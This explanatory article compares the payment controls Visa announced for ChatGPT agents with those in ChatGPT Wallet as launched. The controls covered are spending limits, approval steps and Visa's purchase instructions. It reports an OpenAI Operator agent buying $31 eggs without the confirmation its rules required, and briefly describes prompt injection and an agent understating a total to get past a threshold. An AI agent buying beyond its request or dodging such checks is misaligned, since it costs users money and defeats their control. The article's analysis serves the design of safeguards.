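# Spending limits, approval steps and merchant restrictions in Visa's ChatGPT payments

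## What Visa announced in June 2026 and what OpenAI launched in November

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can now buy products for its users as well as recommend them. It does this through agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, in this case finding and paying for a product. In June 2026 Visa announced that it would bring its payment network into ChatGPT so that agents could pay with Visa cards. In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for agents that it built with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. All three are card networks, which pass payment messages between the seller's bank and the cardholder's bank and set the rules for both.

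Visa's announcement included three controls on what an agent may do with a card: a spending limit that caps the amount, an approval step that makes the agent ask the user before it pays, and a merchant restriction that confines the agent to certain sellers or kinds of seller. As of early December 2026, ChatGPT Wallet requires approval for every purchase. Users cannot yet set a standing limit, by amount, category or period, within which the agent could make later purchases without asking. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes OpenAI as expecting such limits "over time". The plans Steele quotes do not include a list of permitted sellers, which some news reports in June had led readers to expect.

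### How a card purchase works when an agent makes it

At a company event in San Francisco on 10 June, Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave an example of how the payments would work. A customer could tell ChatGPT that they are looking for wireless headphones under $150, and the chatbot would find a pair and buy it (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, Associated Press).

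Suppose that the pair costs $129. The user, the agent and the seller are the visible parties to the sale. Behind them are the seller's bank, the card network and the issuer, which is the bank that gave the user the card. The purchase runs roughly like this:

1. The user links a card to ChatGPT once. The agent does not need the real card number, because the network supplies a payment token, a substitute number that the network can tie to one agent, device or purchase.
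2. The agent puts the headphones in the seller's cart and enters the token at the checkout, where a person would type a card number.
3. The seller sends the token and the amount to its own bank, which passes them to the network. The network matches the token to the real card and forwards the request to the issuer.
4. The issuer approves or declines the charge. It considers whether the account has enough money or credit and whether the charge resembles fraud. The seller gets the answer within seconds and completes the sale or turns it away. This real-time check is the authorization.
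5. The banks move the money afterwards. If the headphones never arrive, or the user insists that they never agreed to buy them, the user can challenge the charge through the issuer. Such a challenge is a dispute, and it can end in a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller.

The authorization request includes the seller's identity, the amount and a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the seller's type of business. It usually does not list the goods. The issuer sees a $129 purchase at an electronics shop, and would see the same thing if the agent had bought a $129 speaker there by mistake.

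In ordinary online shopping, the person who chooses an item also enters the card number, so a completed payment is fairly good evidence that they wanted it. That evidence is weaker when an agent makes the purchase. Ortutay and Sweet report that banks and retailers worry that the customer could overspend, the agent could buy the wrong item, or the customer could later claim they never authorized the purchase. Forestell told them that Visa would handle disputes under essentially the same rules as for any other transaction, but he acknowledged that a case might look different if the customer's intent and the seller's processing were both in order and "something happened in the middle".

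In his example, the $150 limit starts as part of a sentence that the customer types to a chatbot. The agent can misread the limit, lose it halfway through a long search, or apply it to the list price and ignore delivery. For the limit to bind the agent, another party has to store it and compare it with the charge. Visa has a record for this purpose, the purchase instruction, in which its network stores what the user has allowed the agent to buy.

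### Differing accounts of the June announcement

The accounts published on 10 and 11 June differ on what Visa promised about who sets the controls, how often the user must approve purchases and which sellers the agent may use.

In its own account, published on the day of the event, Visa (2026) describes purchases made within "guardrails that the consumer or business sets", including spending limits, "required approval thresholds" and "other permission layers". Further down the page, Visa says it will enforce "user-defined permission controls", such as spending limits, merchant category restrictions and approval requirements.

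The AP published its first report the same afternoon. ABC News ran it as *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026), which lists the guardrails as "spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants" and describes the agent completing purchases at "potentially any merchant that accepts Visa". Ortutay and Sweet's longer text of 11 June keeps both phrases. A third version, Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers*, appeared that day. Its summary lists spending limits, "mandatory approval procedures" and a rule that the agent may use customers' cards only at approved retailers.

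These are quite different products. Someone who read only the Global News summary would expect to confirm every purchase and to find the agent barred from many shops. The AP's longer text appeared in *Fortune* on the same day, under a headline about agents that pay for things "without human approval".

Visa's wording suggests that users would not have to approve every purchase. An approval threshold is an amount above which the agent must ask the user before it buys, and it would be unnecessary if users had to confirm every purchase. Forestell's remarks to the AP also support this reading. He expected people to approve most purchases at first by answering a notification from the agent. He then asked his listeners to imagine doing that a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" Visa evidently thought of approval as a setting that many users would relax with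 experience. It is therefore misleading to call approval "mandatory" without specifying that this applies only to purchases above the threshold.

The AP's two phrases about sellers, which seem to contradict each other, are compatible if the user is the one who approves the merchants. Visa's network can carry a payment to any seller that takes Visa, and the user can then restrict which sellers are allowed. Visa's own page supports this reading. It describes restrictions by merchant category, so a user who allows electronics shops allows all of them, good or bad. It does not contain the phrase "approved merchants", and it gives no sign that Visa or OpenAI would vet sellers and admit only those that pass. A closed list of retailers would also have removed most of what the AP presents as the deal's main novelty, its breadth. Visa's earlier attempts had reached only a single retailer or a small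 set of enrolled merchants.

The AP attributes "approved merchants" to Visa, and someone from the company may well have used those words at the event. Visa's lists are also open-ended, so they could include a control by named seller as well as by category. Still, the written statement is the best evidence of what Visa committed to, and it describes limits that the buyer sets.

The "business" in Visa's phrase "the consumer or business" is most likely a company that sends an agent to buy things, rather than the shop selling them. Visa says the guardrails keep "the buyer in command", and much of the page concerns companies as customers. It mentions procurement, invoicing and possible uses in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Mastercard was pursuing similar customers at the time; the AP describes a coffee shop that authorizes an agent to buy advertising and web services for a launch. The June page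 does not cover the seller's power to refuse an agent.

The word "enforces" is important in Visa's text. The AP reported that OpenAI supplies the technology agents use to make decisions and start purchases, while Visa supplies authorization and fraud monitoring. If Visa enforces the user's limits, the check happens outside the agent, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions cannot approve its own purchase. That would make the limit far more useful than an instruction in a chat. However, the page is promotional and does not explain whether Visa itself would refuse a charge over the limit or pass the information to the issuer and let it decide.

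The accounts also differ on timing. The AP reported that Visa "has embedded" its network in ChatGPT, as if it were already available. Visa wrote that its payment capabilities "will be integrated into OpenAI experiences", and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you*, also took the announcement to be about a future feature. Visa and OpenAI gave no financial terms or details of the fees that sellers or customers would pay.

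### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

Fees were a sensitive issue because they had contributed to the failure of OpenAI's previous attempt, Instant Checkout. Launched on 29 September 2025, it let people buy products inside a ChatGPT conversation. According to Fortune (2025), it ran on a payment protocol that OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe. The first sellers were from the craft marketplace Etsy, and OpenAI promised to add more than a million merchants on the shopping platform Shopify "soon". ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing, and OpenAI clearly wanted to earn revenue from a share of their shopping.

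OpenAI charged sellers 4% of each transaction, or $5.16 on the $129 headphones. ABC News reported that sellers found this too expensive and few signed up. The process was also prone to errors. OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026, about six months after the launch. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) puts it more mildly, saying that the company moved away from the feature and by March had a redesigned service for finding and comparing products. The two accounts are consistent, since OpenAI dropped the checkout but kept product search. Chaya Nayak, who leads product for monetization and payments at OpenAI, has since described the wallet as the next step after that work on product discovery.

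Sellers had to join Instant Checkout, so an agent could buy only from those that had. Nobody presented this as a safety feature, and enrollment didn't necessarily mean that anyone had examined the sellers carefully, but it did keep the agent away from unknown new websites. The June deal and the wallet both drop the enrollment requirement. OpenAI describes the wallet as a payment method that businesses can accept with their existing systems, and it takes no cut of purchases for now, according to CNBC reporting cited in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. This removes the two obstacles that had kept sellers out, but it also means that any restriction on where the agent shops now has to come from somewhere else.

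OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, five months after Visa's announcement. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's actual card details and that requires a security check for every purchase. At launch, it was open only to users in the United States who were at least 18, subscribed to ChatGPT Pro, a paid plan, and held an eligible US-issued card. Access came first through "dots", which a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), describes as OpenAI's always-on AI agents. OpenAI's summary of the product also mentions agents in Codex and ChatGPT Work.

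ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by then and, according to Inquisitr, nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September. Pro subscribers in one country are a fraction of those paying users. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it was being cautious because it wants to learn from real use before it goes further. There is therefore very little experience with the wallet so far, and most of the evidence on how its controls perform has to come from other agents and payment systems.

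### What the wallet does with the headphones

In the wallet, the events in Forestell's example happen in a different order. The customer asks for headphones under $150, and the agent finds a pair and prepares the order, but then has to stop for approval. The customer sees the items, the total and the selected card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) adds that this creates a record of the purchase that the customer authorized the agent to make. The card network provides the payment token, which has its own card number, security code and expiration date, only after the customer approves.

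The seller's checkout therefore processes the token much like any other card, so the seller can take the payment without new equipment. The seller's fraud filters may still block the purchase, as Pogorelec (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* on the day of the launch. Some sellers also refuse agents outright. If the sale succeeds, the user deals directly with the seller, which keeps control of prices, delivery and returns. The user also keeps the card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item.

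The June announcement and the December product compare as follows.

| Control | What Visa described in June 2026 | What ChatGPT Wallet offers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent must ask above a threshold that the consumer or business sets | The user must approve every purchase and pass a security check |
| Limit on amount | The user sets a spending limit and Visa enforces it | None yet; OpenAI expects it "over time" |
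| Limit by seller or category | The user restricts the agent by merchant category; the AP's version has "approved merchants" | None yet; OpenAI expects limits by "purchase categories" over time |
| Limit by period | Visa did not mention one | None yet; OpenAI expects it "over time" |

The wallet's approval rule is stricter than anything in Visa's written statement. Forestell said most purchases would need approval at first, while OpenAI requires it for all of them. In place of spending limits and merchant restrictions, users must for now rely on their own attention. If the agent comes back with a $200 pair and the user approves it, the wallet has no user-set limit to stop the charge. The issuer may still decline it, but the issuer checks available credit and signs of fraud, and doesn't know that the customer wanted to spend less than $150. Under the present design, the user has to notice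 a high price, a wrong item or a doubtful seller on a single approval screen.

OpenAI expects that users will be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting parameters such as spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. Users would approve those purchases in advance, with "enhanced safeguards" that include biometric checks and clear records of authorization. OpenAI gives no date, and an expectation is weaker than a commitment. Visa's June text describes approval thresholds and spending limits that operate together, so an agent could be free to buy a $20 cable, required to ask before buying $129 headphones and unable to buy a $900 television. In OpenAI's description, setting limits is the condition for dropping the check at each purchase. Neither company assures users that they can have both a firm cap and an approval request for every purchase.

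The two companies may also mean slightly different things by "category". Visa's restriction applies to merchants, and a large general store has one category code whether the agent buys milk or a television there. OpenAI writes of purchase categories, which could mean kinds of goods. Enforcing a limit on kinds of goods would require knowing what is in the cart, and the ordinary authorization request does not contain that information. OpenAI may have chosen the phrase loosely, but if it did mean kinds of goods, its control would be finer than the one Visa described and harder for a card network or an issuer to apply.

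### Changes since the launch

The wallet's availability has widened once. American Express announced in a release dated 2 December, distributed by Targeted News Service two days later, that ChatGPT Wallet was reaching more of its cardholders. Apetrei (2026) states in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, another of the paid plans, can now use the wallet if they are in the US, are 18 or over and have access to dots. The expansion covers consumer and small business cards that American Express itself issues, but not Visa or Mastercard. The company timed the rollout for the holiday shopping season and suggests that cardholders ask their agent for gift ideas.

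The controls did not change. Users still review the final cart and confirm each purchase before the agent checks out, and Apetrei mentions no new limit on amount, category or period. Apetrei writes that the agent finds the product and prepares the cart, the cardholder approves, and the card issuer handles validation and risk checks. American Express is both the network and the issuer for these cards, so it can see the check from both sides, whereas Visa depends on thousands of separate banks to make the final decision.

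It remains unclear how much of the system that Visa described in June ChatGPT Wallet uses. Visa named Visa Intelligent Commerce, its product portfolio for agent payments, as the foundation of its deal with OpenAI. The portfolio includes the tokens, the developer tools and the connections through which an agent's purchase reaches the network. In November, Luke Gebb, head of global innovation at American Express, called the wallet the first integration of his company's equivalent, American Express Agentic Commerce Experiences, as Newsroom America reported. Neither OpenAI nor Visa appears to have made the same statement about Visa Intelligent Commerce. It would be natural for the wallet to use it, given the June deal and given that the networks issue the wallet's tokens, but this is an inference. Visa's technical documents describe in some detail how a user's limits can be recorded and checked,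 but those controls may or may not apply to a Visa card in ChatGPT Wallet.

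## The case for limits set in advance

Visa was arguing for limits on agents more than a year before it announced its deal with OpenAI. It launched Visa Intelligent Commerce on 30 April 2025, and Mark Nelsen, its global head of consumer products, explained the idea in an interview for PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. A shopper sets a spending limit, such as $500 for a hotel or an airline ticket. The agent searches the sites, picks a room or a seat and pays for it, and Visa's network enforces the limit. PYMNTS listed OpenAI among the partners that already had access to the system.

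The product has five parts. Visa stores the user's instructions, which are the part that restrains the agent. It also replaces the card number with a payment token, authenticates the user, collects reports on each purchase and, if the user consents, shares their spending habits with the agent to improve its suggestions.

In Visa's argument, an agent that finds headphones and then waits for approval saves its user the search but not the checkout, and for some purchases the wait defeats the purpose. On its product page, Visa gives the example "Buy me tickets for tonight's game", and good seats may be gone by the time the user looks at their phone. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), the two companies want agents eventually to complete transactions "without users manually checking out every time". One of their examples is a Codex agent that buys more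 computing power or access to an online service while it writes software. A developer who leaves it running overnight would be unable and unwilling to approve a $3 charge at two in the morning.

Forestell made the same point about scale in a remark about approving a thousand purchases. Each approval takes some attention, so the total grows with the number of purchases, whereas setting a limit takes one decision however many purchases it covers.

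Visa also keeps the limit in its network, because a limit that exists only in the chat depends on the agent to apply it correctly. An employer who puts a limit on a company card likewise doesn't have to rely on the employee's memory or honesty. Keeping the limit in the network is the most persuasive part of Visa's case, because checking that a charge is below $150 is far easier than checking that an agent has understood a request.

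A cap set too low is also easy to correct. When the purchase fails, the agent prompts the user, who either raises the cap or abandons the purchase.

An agent with limits set in advance can still ask the user for approval. As PYMNTS described the system, users could have the agent request approval for purchases above a certain amount, or pause before it buys from an unfamiliar seller. Visa wants the user to decide beforehand when the agent should interrupt.

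OpenAI shares this aim, but it now requires approval for every purchase and, as Steele reported, expects full delegation only over time. Axios reported that in June the companies did not know exactly what users would see. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, suggested that it might feel similar to Apple Pay or Shop Pay, but shoppers normally confirm each purchase in both services. Visa's developer documents are therefore a better guide than the interviews to how advance limits would work.

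### The documented process, from card to receipt

The most detailed of these documents is Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025). It is a general guide for businesses that want to put a shopping agent on their own website, and does not show how OpenAI configured anything. Visa issued it as a pilot release in September 2025 and revised it twice by December. The guide still marks some features, including the passkey service that authenticates customers, as pilots that "might contain bugs or unfinished work". Bank of America offers its merchant clients a copy of one chapter, *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, with the same fields and the tag "pilot".

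OpenAI may also never use the interface that the guide documents. Visa's separate setup instructions describe a direct connection for companies that run a single branded agent and manage their own tokens, and OpenAI fits that description better than it fits the guide's audience of online businesses. Both connections give access to the same product and share its main parts, but the guide's details may not all apply to ChatGPT.

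With the headphones as the purchase, the process in the guide runs as follows:

1. **Enrollment.** The customer opens an account and adds a card. The agent sends Visa an enrollment request with the customer's phone number and details of their device. Visa creates a token and keeps it pending until the customer has verified their identity.
2. **Authentication.** The customer asks for wireless headphones under $150 and verifies their identity again, this time for the purchase. The usual method is a passkey, a cryptographic key on the customer's device that a face, fingerprint or PIN unlocks.
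3. **Instruction.** The agent files a purchase instruction with Visa and gets back an identification number, which it needs for every later request about this purchase.
4. **Choice.** The agent shows the products that fit best. The customer chooses one, and then chooses which of their cards to use.
5. **Credentials.** The agent sends the instruction's number to Visa and asks for payment credentials for a named seller and a total amount. Visa supplies the tokenized card.
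6. **Payment.** The agent pays with the token.
7. **Report.** The agent informs Visa of the outcome, Visa marks the purchase as completed, and the agent confirms it to the customer.

Visa explains in a starter kit for developers on GitHub that the final report, together with the user's instructions, can also help to resolve disputes.

Step 4 does not fit Visa's argument well. In the interviews, the agent picks the seat and pays for it, but in the guide the customer picks. Visa states that an agent can retrieve credentials only when the customer has enrolled a card and "chosen a purchase intent option". The interface might work without that choice, since no required field records that a person made it. Still, the guide does not describe the kind of purchase Nelsen did, in which nobody is involved between the instruction and the receipt.

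The timing of the identity check also varies. In the guide, it comes before the agent has shown any products, so the customer is authenticating a set of limits. On the product page, an imaginary cardholder named Julie selects a pair of shoes, then uses her passkey when the agent offers to buy them. A real integration in Singapore follows the same order as Julie's purchase. According to Juspay's *VISA Agentic Transactions*, the user selects a product and a card, then authenticates with a passkey. Juspay, a payments company that connects agents to Visa, then files the instruction with the transaction details. The rollout is limited to selected users and merchants.

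In Juspay's version, the instruction mostly records a purchase the user has just approved and does little to limit future ones. A company could evidently use Visa's system either to let agents buy freely below a cap or to run an approval screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet.

### What a purchase instruction contains

Each instruction has one or more "mandates", Visa's word for the individual permissions. The table shows the parts that describe the purchase, with entries an agent might make for the headphones.

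| Part of the instruction | Status in the guide | Purpose | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline threshold | Required | Sets the amount above which payment is to be refused | 150.00 |
| Currency | Required | Gives the currency of the threshold | US dollars |
| Description | Required | Describes the product in free text | Wireless headphones |
| Expiry | Required | Sets the time at which the permission ends | Sunday at midnight |
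| Preferred merchant | Optional | Names a seller the user would like | Blank |
| Quantity | Optional | Gives the number of items | 1 |
| Recurrence | Optional | Shows how often the purchase repeats, such as weekly | Blank |

The agent must also identify the mandate, the card and the device, and supply data about the authentication. It can add a "consumer prompt". Documentation for a code library from CyberSource, Visa's payment-processing subsidiary, describes this as a recap of the user's requests.

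The required fields support Visa's case. An agent cannot file a permission without a maximum amount and an end date, so even a developer who forgets about limits or doesn't want them has to enter both. However, Visa gives no upper bound for either. The sample instruction in the guide has a decline threshold of $10,000, no preferred merchant, and only the word "description" as its description. It expires in July 2026, more than eighteen months after the identity check it contains. These values are placeholders, not advice, but the guide pairs the sample with a successful response, so the format evidently accepts an instruction that restrains the agent very little.

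Visa's three sample requests show how much of what a customer wants fits into the fields. One customer wants everything on a school supply list for less than $100. Another wants black running shoes in size 10.5, rated well by other buyers, for up to $150. The third wants a morning flight from Austin to Chicago on 14 September, with a carry-on and a checked bag, for up to $350. In each request, the price limit has its own field, so a computer can compare it exactly with a charge. The shoe size, the ratings and the morning departure have to go into the description or the recap.

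The agent presumably writes both texts. If it has misunderstood the customer, the instruction it files will contain the same mistake and will therefore match the wrong purchase. The customer could catch the error when they authenticate, if they see what the agent has written. The guide's passkey request includes an amount and a seller's name, but Visa does not specify whether the customer sees either, or which seller the agent should name if it has not found one yet.

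For the school supplies, the agent can file a single mandate for the whole list with a threshold of $100. If it files one mandate for each item, every item gets its own threshold, and the guide has no field for the total. Ten $10 thresholds would add up to $100 but would block a $14 calculator, even if everything else on the list had been cheap.

Some of what Visa promised in June is hard to find in the guide. The term "preferred" merchant suggests only a preference, and Visa does not explain whether it would refuse a purchase from another shop. The guide's field lists contain no merchant category. The mandates in CyberSource's code library do have fields for the category and its code, so the interface could carry a restriction by type of business, but this does not establish that Visa enforces one.

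The guide also lacks the approval threshold that Visa described in June. A developer can tell Visa to refuse everything above $150, but none of the listed fields lets them require the user's approval above $50. Either the company running the agent has to apply such a threshold itself, which would again leave it where the agent's own software could affect it, or Visa handles it outside the purchase instruction's fields.

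### Where the user has to authenticate

The guide gives a separate list of required fields for each kind of request. Comparing the lists shows when the user's presence is necessary.

| Request | Authentication data required? | Amount required |
|---|---|---|
| File an instruction | Yes | Decline threshold |
| Change an instruction | Yes | Decline threshold |
| Cancel an instruction | Yes | None |
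| Fetch payment credentials | Not listed | Total |
| Report the outcome | Not listed | Total |

Suppose the agent finds a much better pair of headphones for $180. It cannot raise the spending limit by itself. Visa gives changing the limit as an example of an update, and an update requires authentication data just as a new instruction does. Filing a second instruction with a higher limit would therefore require the data too. The agent has to go back to the user and justify the higher limit, which is a real barrier for a confused or overeager agent.

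It is less clear how well the rule would hold against a careless or dishonest company that runs an agent. The guide requires the method, result and time of the authentication check. The data that the passkey itself produces are optional when an agent files or changes an instruction, so the required minimum is a report that a check took place. Visa gives no maximum age for that check, so the guide does not rule out using yesterday's authentication for today's increase in the limit.

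Visa probably asks for more than this minimum in practice. In its starter kit, the user authenticates the payment instruction with a passkey before the agent submits it. For direct connections, Visa requires passkeys tied to the consumer's device before the first request, and it admits companies to live payments only after they complete its onboarding and certification. An established company would have a lot to lose by filing false reports. The protection then depends partly on the instruction itself and partly on Visa's supervision of its partners.

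Users also have to authenticate to lower a limit or to cancel. This prevents someone else from interfering with an order, but it adds a step for a user who may have little time to stop an agent. According to CyberSource, the cancellation request is for a consumer who abandons the purchase before the agent has used the payment credentials. After that, the user has to seek a refund from the seller or dispute the charge.

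Visa's case for limits set in advance depends on agents being able to fetch payment credentials without a new identity check each time. Otherwise the user would have to be available for every payment, and the limit would save them no effort. The guide does not list authentication among the required fields for fetching credentials, so an agent can in principle file an instruction to buy headphones on Monday evening and pay on Tuesday while the user is asleep. At the time of payment, Visa checks the agent's digital signature, which identifies the agent but does not show that the user still wants the headphones.

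Visa can still involve the user when an agent requests credentials, because CyberSource may return a "pending" status if the purchase needs additional authentication from the cardholder. An approval threshold would fit naturally here, letting a $40 purchase go straight through but holding a $140 purchase until the user approves it. But CyberSource does not explain what triggers the extra check, and Visa may have intended it for suspected fraud.

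### How Visa matches a purchase to its instruction

Once the user has left, the limit depends on how well Visa compares the payment with the instruction. Visa writes in its guide that filing an instruction allows it to verify that the agent is acting in accordance with the customer's intent, but it does not give the rule it applies. The guide's sample responses are all for successful requests, so a developer cannot learn from them what happens to a purchase that exceeds its threshold.

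Visa has been more forthcoming elsewhere. On its product page, Visa describes two comparisons:

- When the agent asks for credentials, Visa compares the request with the instruction that the user authenticated.
- When the seller submits the charge for authorization, Visa compares the charge with the agent's request for credentials.

The starter kit describes the same sequence in more detail. After the first comparison, Visa sets "network level controls" for the payment. When the authorization request reaches VisaNet, Visa's processing network, those controls are supposed to ensure that the request comes from the intended merchant and is for the correct amount.

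Nelsen told PYMNTS in an interview, "If everything matches, we'll send the transaction to the issuing bank to be approved." Visa's June page had left unclear whether Visa itself would stop a charge over the limit or leave the decision to the issuer. Nelsen's statement partly answers that question, since it most naturally means that a charge that doesn't match never reaches the issuer. A charge that does match still needs the issuer's approval, so the limit is an additional check.

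This design is sensible. The second comparison would protect the user if the seller tried to charge more than the agreed total, even if the agent had made no mistakes. But all of these statements come from Visa, and none includes test results. The product page describes the product as "in the process of development and deployment". A mechanism to link the two sets of merchant identifiers is also missing or at least unfinished, since Visa says one "must be available".

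Matching the shop the agent chose to the one charging the card is difficult. An agent identifies a shop by its website's name and address, but the shop's bank identifies it in the authorization request by other details, which may belong to a parent company or a payment firm. If Visa cannot connect the two, it can confirm that a charge is for $129 but not that the money is going to the shop the agent named. The starter kit describes the merchant check as part of the process, so Visa may have solved the problem by now, though its public pages don't explain how.

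Several other points remain open, and they affect how much a threshold restrains:

- **One charge or several.** Visa does not specify whether the threshold applies to each charge or to all charges under the instruction together. If it applies to each, an agent might buy three pairs at $140 under a $150 instruction, unless the optional quantity field or another control prevents it.
- **Small differences.** A shop may recalculate tax or delivery after the agent has asked for credentials. Visa's phrase "correct amount" could mean an exact match or allow some tolerance.
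- **Expiry.** A sample request asks for payment data that stay valid for 10,080 minutes, which is a week. An agent that fetched them on the last day of an instruction might be able to pay after the instruction had ended, unless Visa checks the expiry again at authorization.
- **The goods.** Product names and quantities are optional when the agent requests credentials, and the seller's authorization request usually doesn't list the goods. Visa has little to compare with the description, which is probably more useful as evidence in a later dispute than as a control on the payment.

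Visa may well have settled all of these points in rules it gives its partners. For anyone outside, the amount has the best-documented check of any part of the instruction, and the description has the weakest.

### A $150 threshold and a $152.59 total

In a made-up example of the two comparisons, a customer asks for headphones under $150, and the agent files an instruction with a decline threshold of $150. It finds a pair for $139.99. Tax and shipping add $12.60, so the total is $152.59, which is $2.59 over the threshold.

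The result depends on whether Visa compares the item price, which is within the limit, or the total, which is not. When the agent requests credentials, Visa requires the total but makes tax and shipping optional, so the total is the only one of these figures it can always compare. Comparing the total would also best protect the customer. If Visa compared item prices, a seller could offer headphones at $20 with $200 for delivery and stay below the threshold. The guide's samples don't show which figure Visa compares, as one of them gives $100 for the subtotal, the tax, the discount and the total.

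Assuming that Visa compares totals and carries out both checks as described, three possible requests would end like this:

| The agent's request for credentials | The seller's charge | Request against instruction | Charge against request |
|---|---|---|---|
| $152.59, the full total | None, because the agent gets no credentials | Refused: $2.59 over the threshold | Not reached |
| $139.99, leaving out tax and shipping | $152.59 | Passes | Refused: the amounts differ by $12.60 |
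| $149.60, for another pair at $137.00 plus $12.60 | $149.60 | Passes | Passes |

The middle row shows why there is a second comparison. An agent that forgets shipping, or understates the total to stay under the threshold, obtains credentials for $139.99, which can't be used for a charge of $152.59. To evade the threshold, the agent would have to deceive Visa about the amount and also persuade the seller to charge the lower figure.

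The agent has two honest options. It can look for a cheaper pair, which would have to cost no more than $137.40 at the same tax and shipping, or it can ask the customer to raise the threshold to at least $152.59, which requires the customer to authenticate again. Many customers would find it silly to be interrupted over $2.59, and some of them will have meant $150 before tax.

A developer who wanted to avoid such interruptions could have the agent add a margin and file $165 when the customer says $150. Most purchases would then go through the first time. The margin would also let the agent buy a pair at $149.99 with $13.50 for tax and shipping, for a total of $163.49. Some customers would accept that, and others would feel that the agent had ignored them. Visa can enforce either limit but cannot know which one the customer had in mind. The sensible remedy is to show the customer the exact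 threshold, with the words "including tax and shipping", before they authenticate, though the guide does not require this.

### From one purchase to a standing limit

The headphones are a single purchase with a description and an end date, so Visa's instruction suits them well. The standing limits OpenAI expects to add are broader. A typical limit might allow a household's agent to spend $200 a month on cleaning supplies and pet food.

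For that permission, the instruction's decline threshold can hold an amount, the expiry can end the arrangement after a year, and the recurrence field can mark it as repeating. An agent could write the category, "cleaning supplies and pet food", in the description, but Visa's published material does not show how Visa would check a shopping cart against those words.

A monthly limit is harder to enforce because someone has to keep a running total of purchases and reset it each month. The guide has no field for a budget over a period, and Visa does not explain whether a threshold on a repeating instruction applies to each purchase or to the total for the period. If it applies to each purchase, a $200 threshold would allow five $180 orders in the same month, or $900 in total.

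Visa could add a running total of spending without changing the basic design, since its network already processes every charge on the token. Some issuers and company-card providers keep such totals for their own customers. Unless Visa or OpenAI provides one for agents, the software that runs the agent would have to keep the total, so a household's monthly budget would depend on the system that Visa's design is meant to limit.

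## The case for approving every purchase

OpenAI chose to have the customer approve every purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, which means nobody has to keep a running total. The main argument for this rule is that agents still make mistakes that a spending limit cannot catch. Visa can check that $149.60 is less than $150, but only the customer knows whether they wanted earbuds or over-ear headphones. A customer who sees the wrong pair in the cart can reject it before paying. If they discover the mistake after paying, they have to return the item or dispute the charge.

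The card networks also have reason to favor the rule, since they depend on cardholders trusting the charges on their statements. According to Newsroom America, Sherri Haymond, who leads digital commercialization at Mastercard, said at the launch that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments".

### The eggs that Operator bought

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. In his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Fowler says he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. It also needed his logins for grocery sites. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31, according to AARP.

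Operator was meant to get a person's approval before "finalizing any significant action", according to a rule quoted by Futurism, but it placed the order without asking Fowler. It treated a request to search as a request to buy, then skipped the confirmation that should have caught the error. The safeguard failed because both steps relied on the same agent's judgment.

A spending limit might not have helped. Many people would let an agent spend $50 on groceries, and that limit would have allowed the egg purchase. A $20 limit would have blocked it, but Fowler had only asked for a price and had no reason to set one. An approval screen would have shown him an order he had never requested.

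This is one incident from a research preview that is now almost two years old. Yash Kumar, who worked on new products at OpenAI, told AARP at the time that Operator "fails miserably at a lot of things". Agents have improved greatly since then, so the incident can't show how often they buy things by mistake today. It is better evidence about the safeguard's design, which relied on the agent to ask for approval.

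### Approval that the agent cannot skip

An agent that has a way to pay can buy something without asking, even if its developer has told it to ask first. Operator evidently had one, presumably a card that Fowler had saved with the grocer. In ChatGPT Wallet, the card network supplies the payment token only after the user approves. If the agent fails to ask, or classes a purchase as too small to need approval, it has no card number to enter at checkout.

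The same arrangement helps against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page or message and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. Planted text might lead an agent to conclude that its user has already agreed to a purchase, but it cannot supply the user's fingerprint. It could still lead the agent to put the wrong product in the cart, and the user would have to notice the mistake before approving.

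However, the wallet can only require approval for payments that go through it. If a user signs an agent in to a shop that has their card on file, the agent may be able to order without a token, much as Operator did. It is unclear from the launch coverage what OpenAI's dots do when they come across a saved card. Unless OpenAI blocks such purchases another way, the user's protection would again depend on the agent asking for approval.

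### From the review screen to the charge

According to Constantin, the wallet's steps are the review screen, the security check, the record of the approval, the token and finally the charge to the real card. The record could serve as evidence if the user later disputes the charge.

According to the launch reports by Constantin, Pogorelec and Steele, the user reviews the items, the total and the card. None of the reports mentions the seller, though OpenAI probably shows the seller's name on the screen. A user checking a purchase from an unfamiliar shop needs that name as much as the price.

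The launch coverage also leaves open who verifies the face or fingerprint check. The user's phone could perform it and OpenAI's app could report the result to the network. Alternatively, the phone could use a payment passkey, which would let the network verify the approval itself instead of relying on OpenAI's report. The user would probably notice little difference between the two.

### How a passkey ties a card to a device

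Visa describes a passkey service in its developer guide, though not specifically for ChatGPT Wallet. The service follows FIDO (Fast Identity Online), an industry standard for signing in without a password. The user's device signs a message with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with a matching public key. An agent that runs on a company's servers doesn't have the secret key, so it cannot sign for the user.

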